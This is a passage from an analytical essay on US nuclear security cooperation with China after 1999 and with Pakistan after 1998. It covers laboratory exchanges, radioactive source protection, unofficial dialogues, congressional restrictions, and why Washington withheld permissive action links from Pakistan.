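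Hecker now believes that China was more interested in how American laboratories worked, "the 'how' rather than the 'what'". Los Alamos combined weapons work with open research and had close links to universities, and Chinese leaders wanted institutions like it. In 1981 Vice Premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, a Los Alamos physicist, what he would do to bring Chinese science up to Western standards. Rosen advised sending several hundred of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year. Fang immediately asked whether Los Alamos would take some. Rosen realized this was the main reason he had been invited, and he persuaded Washington to agree to the request.

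Most of the eight subjects listed in 1994 were basic or applied science, which also supports Hecker. China's later actions support him too. The weapons academy built laser and X-ray facilities similar to the American ones, bought supercomputers and opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students in 2021. It did this mainly to keep its weapons reliable without nuclear tests, and partly to pass on tacit knowledge before the people who had carried out the tests retired.

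The two views are compatible, because different people in China could want different things. The officers and engineers at Lop Nur handled weapons every day and would naturally ask about locks. The head of a research institute would care more about laboratories and recruits. Chinese intelligence agencies clearly wanted warhead designs. But Hecker's view raises a difficulty for his own program. If China mainly wanted to build laboratories as good as Los Alamos, the basic research he wanted to use to build trust would have served that aim directly, and weapons safety might never have followed. He replies that China built the laboratories anyway and that the United States lost one of its few ways to observe them.

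### Whether China has locks

Nobody outside China has shown publicly that its weapons have permissive action links. The request to Agnew suggests China had no satisfactory ones in 1982, though it might have had a simple lock and wanted a better one. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought China might have received help with locks from Russia, but his account of their white paper gives no evidence for this.

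The timing makes it possible, since Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began to work together in 1992. In May 1993 specialists from Snezhinsk went to Mianyang to calibrate sensors that measure very high pressures, and in July the head of the Chinese academy visited Russia at the invitation of Viktor Mikhailov, the minister who later signed the warhead safety agreement with the United States. Russian institutes badly needed money, and Soviet designers had worked on such safeguards since the 1960s. The contacts continued at least until 2020, when the academy sent medical supplies to its Russian partners with a letter about their long friendship.

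But Hecker's review of published Russian sources suggests that the two countries worked mostly on science relevant to weapons, and much less on safety and security. This is weak evidence, since neither government would be likely to publish an account of a lock. China could also have built simple locks on its own, as the Soviet Union could in the 1960s. It is harder to judge whether Chinese engineers built one that a skilled thief could not wire around.

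Careful procedures may have been enough in 1994, when China had a small arsenal and could keep its warheads in guarded storage. China may now have about 600 warheads, and Hecker expects its forces to become more ready to launch. As more weapons leave storage, a Chinese commander's ability to fire one without orders will depend more on whether it has a lock.

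## China since 1999: cooperation through civilian institutes

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories never resumed the exchanges that ended in 1999. After a few years the United States went back to helping China protect nuclear and radioactive material, but it worked mostly with civilian institutes. Chinese weapons scientists and officers still met Americans at workshops and conferences. They could discuss nuclear risks there, but the two sides had no joint projects.

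### Qian's two conditions

By late 2003 the time seemed right to try again. Secretary of State Colin Powell had called relations with China the best since President Nixon's first visit, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made US officials more afraid of nuclear terrorism. In January 2004 Siegfried Hecker stopped in Beijing on his way home from North Korea and met Hu Side, the former head of China's weapons academy. Hu wanted to resume technical cooperation and was especially interested in preventing terrorism at the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

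Hu said a senior US Department of Energy official would first have to write to General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of developing and making China's nuclear weapons. Linton Brooks, who ran the part of the department responsible for the American weapons laboratories, had already sent such a letter, but Qian wanted a new one stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

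Brooks favored resuming the exchanges and tried several times to do so in 2005 and 2006. According to Hecker, Brooks could get other officials to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but what the Cox Report had implied about Chinese spying kept them from agreeing that it had been beneficial. Brooks eventually told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it and look to the future.

Some evidence supported the statement Qian wanted, since what Americans saw at Lop Nur had improved US estimates of the power of Chinese weapons. But this benefit was awkward to mention in a friendly letter, and officials who believed China had stolen warhead designs would hardly have thought it a fair trade.

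General Qian insisted on the sentence because the accusations had hurt him and his colleagues at home. Most Chinese people knew very little about their country's nuclear weapons program, so when Chinese media reported the American claim that its advances had depended on espionage, the public generally believed it. People began to snicker at the pioneers of the nuclear, missile and satellite programs, who were hurt that even family and friends seemed to believe the story. The government held a gala and gave them medals. Hecker heard this account from Chinese nuclear scientists, who were not neutral.

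Even with the letter, the exchanges might not have resumed. Hu told Hecker that the academy mainly wanted to work together on fundamental science, which would let China improve its research at a lower cost. In August 2004 Hecker's group listed possible projects with the benefits and risks of each, including computer modeling and the study of how materials deform under stress, both of which are useful to weapons designers. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests before it stopped, against 1,054 American and 715 Soviet ones, so it had more to learn from such work than Russia did. Since the Bush administration would not write "mutually beneficial," it was unlikely to approve these projects. Barack Obama said during his 2008 campaign that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration did not meet Qian's conditions either.

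The two sides disagree about who ended the program. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in *Taking Stock*, a collection edited by Roberts (2020), that the American side halted it. Hecker writes that China did, which is formally correct.

### Radioactive sources and a training center

The civilian institutes had their own ties to American laboratories before the exchanges of the 1990s. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and that year the Department of Energy began training Chinese specialists in *safeguards*, the measurements and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. This group set up the accounting systems for China's first two nuclear power plants.

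In May 2005 Los Alamos led a demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, where the two countries had equipped a model vault in 1998. The demonstration again showed how accounting, safeguards and physical protection work together. Brooks attended the opening with the chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority. Hu had warned that officials would play a bigger part in any future cooperation, and Chinese participants had instructions not to call it "lab-to-lab".

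The work for the Olympics took some persuasion. Hecker's Chinese colleagues first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. Over several visits, the Americans talked about the 2001 attacks and the nuclear material the Soviet Union had left at its Semipalatinsk test site. The approaching Games also gave the Chinese government a deadline.

One danger was a *dirty bomb*, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer and sterilize equipment, and they rarely guard them as heavily as armies guard warheads. American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of 11 facilities at eight sites, which held 7 million curies of radioactive material (one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second). That is more than a thousand times the amount in a typical cancer-treatment machine,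 which contains a few thousand curies. The program also removed thousands of sources from 13 sites.

Securing radiation sources for the Beijing Games was easier to agree on than anything involving the weapons academy. An American could recommend a stronger door for a hospital's radiation source without learning about China's arsenal or revealing anything about the US one. The United States also had a direct interest, since thousands of Americans would be in Beijing for the Games.

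In 2011 the United States and China agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security. Relations were fairly good at the time. That January, Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao had called for broader and deeper cooperation, according to a Sandia paper by Pregenzer. The center opened in March 2016 in Fangshan, on the edge of Beijing, and trains people from China and neighboring countries to protect and account for nuclear material. The China Institute of Atomic Energy became its main source of technical expertise. The center is probably the most durable result of the cooperation, because Chinese instructors can keep teaching there whether or not Americans visit.

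### How much reached military sites

American specialists cannot say how much of this China's military sites adopted. Hecker admits they lost track of those sites when their direct connection to the weapons academy ended. Yet he believes the cooperation greatly improved security "at all Chinese nuclear sites", because the academy could learn from China's civilian institutes.

He may be right about the academy. A method for weighing plutonium or checking a door alarm works equally well in a civilian vault and a military one, and a Chinese specialist can teach it without Americans present. The academy also had people able to apply the help, since some of its scientists had worked on the 1998 demonstration.

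But Hecker describes no visit after 1999 on which an American saw the new methods at a military site. The academy designs warheads, while the armed forces keep the finished ones, so better accounting at a laboratory in Sichuan would not show that a missile base had improved its guards or put locks on its warheads. In Russia, by contrast, participants in the TOBOS project could later tell the Americans what the Ministry of Defense had done with the monitoring system.

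Some experts wanted the United States and China to resume direct exchanges between their laboratories, but the two countries did not. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear weapons, urged them to begin with "less sensitive activities that are identified as mutually beneficial", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

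### Weapons scientists at a university

Chinese weapons scientists could still meet Americans in unofficial talks. *Track 2* talks involve only experts from outside government, while *Track 1.5* talks also include officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. Santoro (2022) notes in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that people use the terms differently.

Hecker left Los Alamos for Stanford University in 2005. As a professor, he could work with people who had stayed away from the official program. Most of the Chinese analysts at Stanford's workshops were from the academy's institute in Beijing, which does the theory and computing for warhead design. After 2013 China severely restricted their foreign travel, so Stanford held the workshops at its center at Peking University. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Hecker and Brandt, 2026)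 summarizes the work from 2014 to 2020.

Specialists from Sandia taught the Chinese analysts to study terrorism through scenarios. An analyst might list everything a group would have to do to steal a radioactive source and use it, then work out where guards, sensors or the police could best stop the group. Participants can practice on an imaginary hospital, so nobody has to describe a real site. The specialists and analysts also discussed nuclear forensics, which uses the composition of seized material to find out where it came from.

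North Korea's weapons program interested both sides. Hecker visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010 and met Hu and his colleagues after each trip. He had seen North Korean facilities that the Chinese had not, and they could compare his descriptions with the early years of their own program. Each side passed what it learned to its government. Hecker briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's, but he concedes that his assessments had little effect on American policy.

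### What fifteen years of talks changed

The main Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons began in 2004. By 2019 there had been 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency had spent about $5 million on them. At their height, the Beijing meetings drew more than 80 people, including officers of the Chinese missile force.

Roberts, a former Pentagon official who took part, judges that the talks succeeded beyond expectations. The participants corrected misunderstandings, developed a common vocabulary and trained younger experts. In 2008 the Americans even heard their Chinese counterparts argue about whether China should keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They learned that Party leaders wanted to address doubts about China's small force by improving its quality first, because a large increase in numbers would not fit the country's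 "peaceful rise". This insight was useful only for a short time, because China has since expanded its arsenal considerably.

Roberts also describes the failures. The two sides never agreed on what could cause a nuclear crisis or on joint steps to prevent one. By 2009 they had a long list of each country's misperceptions of the other, but their leaders showed little interest in correcting them. The United States did not adapt its policy to what the American participants learned. The Chinese experts apparently all advised accepting an American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, but the Party turned it down.

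Explaining a danger could backfire. American participants worried that China kept nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in the same places, because in a war the United States might hit the nuclear ones by mistake. The Chinese participants replied that this concern made them more confident that keeping the missiles together was right. A weaker state has a reason to keep a risk that frightens its enemy, because that fear can help with deterrence.

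The Chinese participants also argued that the stronger country should be more open, because the weaker one is more vulnerable to hidden capabilities. They rejected the American view that specialists can build trust from below, which Hecker's plan in the 1990s had assumed. They thought leaders have to trust each other first, and that the laboratory exchanges of that decade had shown what happens when they don't.

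In 2019 the Pentagon stopped funding the unofficial talks, partly because fewer senior Chinese officers were attending and each meeting produced fewer new insights. Washington had also threatened to end the talks unless China agreed to official ones, and it felt it had to carry out the threat, which left it with neither kind. Chinese experts later complained that the American desire for official talks had hindered unofficial ones that both sides found useful.

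Some meetings continue. On 28 and 29 July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, held a Track 2, or unofficial, meeting at the Center of Excellence with two Chinese organizations, one of which runs the center. The experts discussed the security of new types of reactors, the use of AI to detect intruders, and how to discourage states from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. They also identified areas where their governments could cooperate. But NTI says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security, so the two governments have no official program through which to act on the suggestions.

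### "Containment Breach" and the case for restriction

In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China called for much tighter limits on scientific work with China. Its report, *Containment Breach*, counts about 4,350 research papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved Chinese partners and acknowledged Department of Energy support. About 2,200 of them involved institutions that the committee considers part of China's defense research and industry. At least 24 involved the weapons academy or its institutes.

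Some of the examples are troubling. In 2012 the academy set up a center for high-pressure research whose English website does not mention the connection. The Commerce Department put the center on its list of restricted organizations in 2020, but American scientists kept publishing with it. In a 2025 paper on high-altitude nuclear explosions, researchers from the academy acknowledged using software that the Department of Energy had helped fund. The committee also obtained a document that it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons.

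Defenders of such research usually answer that it is unclassified and anyone can read the results. The committee replies that a partner gets much more than the published paper: hands-on laboratory work, raw data, unpublished findings and conversations with leading experts. Hecker's own account shows how much this tacit knowledge can matter. He writes that Chinese scientists who returned from the United States taught the weapons academy how to check computer codes and tie them to experiments. If China's weapons program gained more from learning how American laboratories work than from stolen designs, guarding classified documents is not enough to protect the American lead.

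The committee also complains that the exchange is one-sided, because American scientists have no comparable access to Chinese defense laboratories. It found that the Department of Energy did not open a research security office until 2023 and does not check projects after funding them, even when it has required precautions. These are strong reasons to restrict research with the academy, and they are stronger now than in 1994, when China had a small arsenal and outdated laboratories.

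The evidence for restricting everything else is weaker. Papers with the weapons academy make up only about one in 180 of the total. The figure of 2,200 includes work on any subject with any university that China's defense science agency helps to run. Nobody can tell from a count of joint papers how many of them contributed to a weapon, and the committee recommends a damage assessment to find out. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) therefore went too far in concluding that the United States had "unknowingly funneled research funding into China's nuclear industry". The committee also repeats the Cox Report's conclusions in its history of the problem without mentioning the doubts that other investigators raised about them.

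Hecker thinks the new report "sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report". He mainly objects that China has already caught up in many fields, so the United States should protect the areas where it still leads but concentrate on staying ahead. That is a reasonable general strategy, but it does not explain why an American laboratory should help a Chinese weapons institute in an area where the United States still leads. He is more convincing on nuclear security, where a better-guarded Chinese vault makes both countries safer. The Foreign Service Journal, a magazine for American diplomats, calls the two countries' civil nuclear cooperation "mutually beneficial", the phrase Qian had wanted, but acknowledges real risks of military use and loss of intellectual property.

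The committee recommends banning the Department of Energy from funding research with any organization on a US government restricted list. The weapons academy has been on the Commerce Department's list since 1997, when the laboratory exchanges were still going on. The ban would rule out the basic science that Hecker hoped would build trust, and probably also joint research on protecting the academy's plutonium. Congress could exempt the protection work at little risk, since equipment such as door sensors does not improve warheads. But the academy would still lose the basic science, which it had mainly wanted.

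## Pakistan since 1998: fences and training, but no weapon locks

Between 2001 and 2007 the United States secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and material. The money paid for training and for equipment such as fences, sensors and night-vision goggles. The United States decided not to supply permissive action links. Pakistan would probably have refused them anyway, because its officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

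### From the nuclear tests to the American offer

Pakistan carried out six nuclear tests on 28 and 30 May 1998, about two weeks after India's, and the United States responded with sanctions. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf took power in a coup. Around that time Pakistan set up the Strategic Plans Division, a military office that manages the arsenal, and in 2000 it created the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and commanders, to oversee the whole nuclear program.

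Earlier supervision had been weak. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who directed arms control affairs in the Strategic Plans Division, writes in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (2009) that no single office had been responsible for it and that managers had no authority to question what the scientists did. One of those scientists, A.Q. Khan, used this freedom to supply Libya, North Korea and Iran with uranium enrichment technology. His network became public in 2004.

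In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016), they discussed bomb design and devices for spreading radioactive material. Pakistan later put both men under house arrest but never charged them. A lock on a warhead would not have stopped them from sharing what they knew. Their visit gave the US and Pakistani governments a reason to watch the people in Pakistan's nuclear program more closely.

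After the attacks of 11 September, Musharraf reportedly ordered the arsenal moved to at least six new secret locations. Pakistan was hiding its weapons from the United States, because its leaders did not know whether the Americans would bomb their nuclear sites if they refused to help against the Taliban, the movement that ruled Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden. In October, Secretary of State Colin Powell went to Islamabad and offered US help with nuclear security.

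American officials may also have wanted the weapons moved. Grotto and Hammer report in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* that Powell's deputy, Richard Armitage, pressed Musharraf to move warheads to safer places and to dismiss intelligence officers with suspected Taliban ties. Both accounts can be true, because a new site could protect a weapon from thieves as well as from American bombers.

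On 10 October, a US administration official publicly denied that the two governments had discussed nuclear security since the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security*. A South Asian diplomat said the same day that such talks had continued.

### What the $100 million bought

Grotto and Hammer pieced together the contents of the package in 2009 from press reports and experts, since the details were still classified.

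| Likely purpose | Reported help |
|---|---|
| Keeping intruders out of nuclear sites | Fencing, intrusion detectors, electronic surveillance, identification systems |
| Responding to an attack | Helicopters, night-vision goggles |
| Finding stolen or smuggled material | Nuclear detection equipment |
| Screening staff | A model for a personnel reliability program |
| Teaching | Training for Pakistani staff in the United States, and money for a training center in Pakistan |

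This came to about $17 million a year, whereas the Nunn-Lugar program could spend up to $400 million in its first year. Pakistan had far fewer weapons to protect, but this was still a small budget for a program that had to cover helicopters.

The *personnel reliability program* was probably the most useful item for its price. It continually checks the mental stability, loyalty and trustworthiness of people who work with nuclear weapons. An American can explain how to run such checks without learning where anyone works, and Pakistani officers can decide which debts, friends or opinions should disqualify somebody. Pakistan set up one program for soldiers and a matching one for civilians, with some reviews as often as every three months. According to Joshi and Kassenova, the United States seems to have contributed only basic guidelines and discussions.

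Pakistan also introduced a system of material control and accounting, with surprise inspections that tally both the nuclear material a plant produces and its waste. Khan thinks American laboratory procedures may have been the model. He gives an example of what experienced colleagues can teach. A thief who works out the level that sets off a sensor's alarm can steal amounts just below it, so a guard who knows this trick will compare the records with the stock even when no alarm has gone off.

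The equipment's destination is less certain. According to *Dawn*'s summary of the *New York Times* report that revealed the program, some of the equipment secured warheads and nuclear material, and some protected laboratories. Khan, however, writes that the Strategic Plans Division studied Powell's offer, accepted the training and declined any technology that seemed intrusive or likely to compromise secrecy. He also thinks Pakistan is unlikely to accept foreign sensors at any sensitive site.

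Both accounts may be biased, because American officials wanted to show that the money had made the weapons safer, and Pakistani officers wanted to show that they had kept foreigners away from the weapons. The type of equipment helps a little in judging between the accounts. Pakistan had little reason to keep fences or goggles away from its weapons, since the United States could not easily use them to locate a depot. It could use an electronic surveillance system for that, so such a system may have ended up at a port or a laboratory instead.

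Khan himself suggested a way to use American sensors without revealing where the weapons were. Pakistan's rivers and canals force traffic onto a limited number of bridges, so radiation detectors at the main Indus crossings could detect stolen material on the move, and other sensors there could detect explosives. Separate American programs already provided help that did not require Pakistan to disclose weapon locations. They installed scanners for shipping containers at Port Qasim, near Karachi, and helped Pakistan write and enforce its export controls.

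### What Washington could check

The United States could not reliably check how Pakistan used most of this help. To do so, American inspectors would have had to visit the protected sites or at least read detailed reports on them. Pakistan refused both, because either could have helped Washington locate Pakistan's warheads and estimate how much nuclear material the country was producing. In 2008 a Pakistani officer called American access to its weapons facilities a "red line".

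In April 2008 Pakistani media reported a State Department proposal to station an official at the embassy in Islamabad who would coordinate nuclear matters and have access to the National Command Authority. This would have given an American regular contact with the people who decide whether to use the bomb, though not entry to a depot. Even this limited proposal caused a brief uproar, according to Joshi and Kassenova.

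American officials admitted that their knowledge was limited. Admiral Michael Mullen, the highest-ranking US military officer, said in September 2008 that he believed Pakistan's weapons were secure, but added, "They're not my weapons. And there are limits to what I know." Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Department of Energy, said there was "not a lot of transparency into" how Pakistan spent the funds, but he thought they were well spent. A former official who had worked on the program was more doubtful, telling the *New York Times* that "you are never sure what you really accomplished", the NZ Herald reported.

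Some failures were visible from outside. The training center was supposed to open in 2007 but was still unfinished that November. Most of the benefit would have to come from how guards behaved at secret depots, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a building site.

Washington also had trouble tracing much larger sums. In April 2008 congressional auditors concluded that Pakistan might not have used at least $2 billion of American counterterrorism money as intended. Administration officials worried that Pakistan had spent much of it on weapons better suited to fighting India. Night-vision goggles and helicopters could also be diverted for use against India. Washington seems to have accepted this risk because the alternative was to give no help.

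### How the program became public

The *New York Times* learned of the program in 2004 and held the story for three years at the White House's request, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NY Times Says It Held Back Story on Pakistan-US Nuclear Security Program*. In November 2007 Musharraf declared a state of emergency and suspended the constitution, renewing questions abroad about who controlled the bombs. On 11 November the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had sent intrusion detectors and identification systems worth tens of millions of dollars (Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security*). The *Times* asked the White House again, and officials dropped their objection because so many details were already known. The paper published a fuller account on 18 November.

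Pakistan replied the next day, confirming the program but playing it down. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) quotes the Foreign Office as calling the cooperation "essentially in the nature of rudimentary training and ideas to strengthen security and surveillance". The Foreign Office also said the equipment was basic and was used to stop smuggling at ports and other exit points.

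Secrecy had suited both governments. It spared Musharraf from explaining to his public why Americans were involved with Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and the Bush administration from defending spending on the arsenal of a country that had just produced A.Q. Khan's network. But it also left both publics unprepared when the story came out, and Pakistanis could easily believe that the United States had obtained more than their leaders admitted.

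### Feroz Khan on what a lock would reveal

Unlike the rest of the package, the locks raised the problem of revealing weapon secrets. In *Interview with Brig Feroz Hassan Khan*, Singh (2005) asked Khan about reports that Washington was sharing these locks, known as permissive action links. Khan replied that installing one requires the recipient to share its weapon's design and details of how the system works. He said no country would give away such secrets, so there was "a problem at both the supplier and recipient end". But he thought Pakistan could learn from more experienced nuclear powers in a limited and generic way, for example about accounting for nuclear material and checking the reliability of staff.

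An American could have had a legitimate reason to ask for the weapon's design. An engineer who fits a lock needs to know how the arming signal travels through the weapon, how much room there is and what power is available. Without this information, the lock might fail when the weapon has to work, or a thief might find a way around it. But an intelligence agency could use the same information to work out roughly how big the warhead is, which missiles could carry it and perhaps how to disable it, so Pakistan could not give it to the engineer without also exposing these secrets.

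Generic advice on locks, like the advice Soviet scientists received in 1963, would have been less useful by 2001 because anyone could read about the general idea of a coded lock in a library. Pakistan needed help with the difficult parts, such as how to test a lock and what mistakes to avoid. Americans could have offered some of this help as negative guidance on a switch that Pakistani engineers had built and tested outside a warhead. Pakistan would have had to describe the switch but not the bomb.

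Grotto and Hammer write that a "Liaison Committee" of American and Pakistani scientists met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure command-and-control codes, and that Americans later trained Pakistanis to use the resulting systems. A method for generating codes and confirming that an order is genuine does not depend on what is inside the warhead. If their account is right, the two countries shared a part of weapon control that they could separate from the weapon's design. But the account rests on press reports, and it leaves unclear whether the codes unlocked anything inside a weapon or only confirmed that an order was genuine.

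Mahmud Ali Durrani, a retired Pakistani major general, wrote *Pakistan's Strategic Thinking and the Role of Nuclear Weapons* (2004) for Sandia's center for cooperative monitoring. He wanted the more basic kind of American help, and recommended modern intruder detectors, a better personnel reliability program, and training in physical protection from the International Atomic Energy Agency or the United States. He based his favorable view of existing security partly on visits to a research institute and a power plant. These are civilian sites, so his study could not show how well Pakistan protected its warheads.

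Durrani also thought nuclear war by miscalculation needed attention before theft or accidents did. A lock would not prevent such a war, because leaders who misread an Indian attack would have the codes. He recommended adding hotlines between the two governments and keeping the weapons apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them.

### Why Washington said no

According to Dawn, the Bush administration debated whether to share the locks and decided that the law did not allow it. The administration had relied on the law since October 2001, when an official told the Arms Control Association that it was "mindful" of its obligations under the Atomic Energy Act and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

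The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a stronger objection to sharing locks with Pakistan than with China, because it counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state and bans helping such states gain control over nuclear weapons. A lock arguably falls under that ban, since it gives a government better control of its bombs. But Pakistan already had the bombs and control over them, and a lock would mainly have stopped unauthorized people in Pakistan from setting one off.

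The broad reading of the treaty would also prohibit the night-vision goggles that Washington bought for Pakistani guards, because equipping guards also strengthens a government's control over its weapons. The nonproliferation analyst Sharon Squassoni suggested avoiding the problem by helping Pakistan secure its nuclear material and personnel rather than its weapons. Much of the aid package fits that description. If some of the equipment did protect warheads, American officials must have thought that the treaty allowed help outside a weapon but not inside it, a distinction that is not in the text.

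The Atomic Energy Act was the firmer obstacle, because the useful details of American locks were classified. Joshi and Kassenova add that the Act requires a nuclear cooperation agreement before even the non-nuclear parts of a bomb can be exported. The United States had turned down Pakistan's request for such an agreement. Congress could have changed the law, but the administration would have had to ask publicly, while the whole program was secret and A.Q. Khan's sales were in the news.

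A full explanation of a modern lock would also have taught Pakistan something about American warheads. Joshi and Kassenova suggest that US officials may have feared that Pakistan would pass the information to China, although they found no public evidence that officials said so. The fear would have been reasonable, because China had helped Pakistan produce nuclear material and may have given it a weapon design, and one of Pakistan's scientists had sold secrets to three governments.

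Khan himself raises the readiness argument, that a lock can encourage a state to deploy and disperse its weapons. He calls permissive action links devices for *deployed* weapons, and Pakistan did not normally deploy any. Samar Mubarakmand, a leading scientist in the program, has said that Pakistan stores its weapons in three or four parts at three or four locations and assembles a weapon only if it has to launch it. A thief or a rogue officer would therefore have to raid several places. With trustworthy locks, Pakistani generals might have felt safe giving up this arrangement.

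However, the Congressional Research Service points out that a weapon's uranium or plutonium core may be easier to steal when it is stored separately, and that more sites give thieves more places to try. Locks and separate storage deal with different dangers. Separate storage makes a quick unauthorized launch very hard, but a terrorist group that wants material for its own crude bomb might prefer to find the core by itself.

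Later events weakened the readiness argument. In April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 kilometers that can carry a small nuclear warhead. Pakistan developed it without American locks, and Pakistani officials said they needed it to stop a sudden Indian attack with conventional forces. Because of its short range, the missile has to be near the front to be useful, and commanders may have to assemble it early in a crisis. A former Pakistani official said in July 2016 that the country had not yet deployed such weapons. If it does, the US refusal to share locks will have failed to keep Pakistan's weapons in storage and may have left the ones near the front less secure.

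### Why Pakistan did not want them

Pakistanis worried that any American technology in their warheads could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable them, such as a circuit triggered by a certain code or radio signal. An engineer can hide such a circuit among the thousands of components on a modern chip, and a buyer might test the lock a hundred times without triggering the circuit.

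Pakistan had good reason to think Washington might want such a switch. The United States had tried since the 1970s to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, and it had cut off aid in 1990 and imposed sanctions in 1998 over the nuclear program. Even a friendly American president would probably want to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Washington would therefore have the strongest motive to disable Pakistan's weapons just when Pakistan thought it needed them most, whatever it had promised in peacetime.

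Pakistan's fear of spying extended beyond the locks. Its small arsenal depends on staying hidden, and its officers believed the United States had plans to seize it. In November 2001 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that an American unit had explored an operation to disarm Pakistani weapons. At her confirmation hearing in January 2005, Condoleezza Rice said the government was "prepared to try to deal with" the danger of a radical coup, and many took this as a hint at such plans. When Singh asked about a later version of Hersh's story, Khan called it too absurd to comment on. But he also wrote that such reports had convinced Pakistanis they must guard the program against allies as well as enemies.

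In May 2011 American commandos flew into Pakistan without permission and killed bin Laden in Abbottabad. The raid had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but Pakistanis openly asked whether the United States or India could raid a warhead depot the same way. Any officials in the Strategic Plans Division who had refused to tell Americans where the weapons were must have felt they had been right.

Accepting a lock would also have looked like a loss of control. The bomb is a source of national pride, and Pakistani governments had told the public for years that it was safe. A foreign lock would have suggested that it was not safe, or that Pakistan had given the Americans a say in its use. In November 2009, an official said Pakistan would "pick and choose" its nuclear security measures and accept only "non-intrusive" ones. Training was acceptable because Pakistanis could go to an American laboratory,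 listen, and use as much of the advice as they liked.

### Pakistan's own locks

Rumors that the United States had supplied locks began in 2003. Pakistan denied the rumors and said it had developed its own locks without outside help, and former Pakistani officers have repeated this. Joshi and Kassenova also conclude that Washington did not transfer the technology and that Pakistan has probably installed its own variant.

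Pakistan can make centrifuges and ballistic missiles, so it could certainly have put a coded lock in a weapon's arming circuit. It is harder to establish what kind of lock it has. Current and former Pakistani officials describe a rule that at least two people, and in some cases three, must authenticate the launch codes. The rule could refer to a lock in the warhead, but it could equally refer to a procedure for checking orders, which a group of disloyal officers might agree to ignore. Khan mentions "physical safety and firewalls built into the weapon system", but this is too general to show how much skill it would take to get around the barriers.

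Nobody outside Pakistan has publicly confirmed seeing such a lock. Musharraf told a journalist in 2009 that his government had given American nonproliferation experts insight into the command system, but General Tariq Majid, who then chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, ruled out sharing any sensitive information about the arsenal. Musharraf may have meant a briefing with charts. Pakistani officials also have a reason to claim good locks even if they lack them, since doubts about security invite the foreign interference they fear. It is plausible that a lock exists, but there is no public evidence that it matches a late American one.

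The quality of the lock matters less in peacetime, when weapons are stored in pieces, because there is no complete bomb to unlock. A poor lock becomes dangerous after officers assemble a weapon and load it onto a truck.

### What the help achieved

American officials and analysts have mostly judged Pakistan's nuclear security to be good. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, credits substantial American assistance with making the arsenal "largely safe and secure during peacetime". In September 2014 a former US official said terrorists were very unlikely to get a weapon or nuclear material from a Pakistani facility, and attributed this to "extraordinary measures" by Pakistan's own government and army.

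The second explanation probably accounts for more of the improvement. By about 2009 Pakistan had some 10,000 people guarding its nuclear sites, and its security and intelligence divisions later grew to more than 25,000. American aid of $17 million a year was equivalent to $1,700 for each of the first 10,000. Pakistan also had strong reasons to act without American money, after the meeting with bin Laden and the embarrassment over A.Q. Khan. American training may have made these efforts more effective, but nobody can measure by how much because outsiders have not seen the sites before or after.

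Others doubted that good procedures would be enough. The Pakistani physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy responded to an optimistic article with a letter, *"Trust Us" Is Not Enough in Pakistan*, published by the Arms Control Association. He pointed out that the same state had failed to protect its constitution from coups and its most prominent politicians from murder. In January 2011 Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, was shot by a member of his own security detail, which raised questions about how well Pakistan screens its guards. Armed groups also attacked the army's headquarters in 2009, a naval base in Karachi in 2011 and the Kamra air base in 2012. Salik and Luongo, in *Challenges for Pakistan's Nuclear Security*, note that none of the military targets attacked by the time they wrote had contained nuclear weapons or their components. The attacks show that militants could get into well-guarded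 bases, but they did not test the guards who protect nuclear weapons.

Lewis's qualification about peacetime is important. Michael Krepon, an American specialist on South Asia, explained that in a crisis with India the Pakistani army would have to move weapons out of storage, because satellites can identify the storage sites and India might destroy the weapons there. On the road, the weapons would have fewer guards and a higher risk of accidents and theft by insiders. The depot fences, which American money may have helped build, would no longer protect them. In March 2016, Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, made a similar point about battlefield weapons, telling senators that Pakistan could not make them as secure once it had deployed them.

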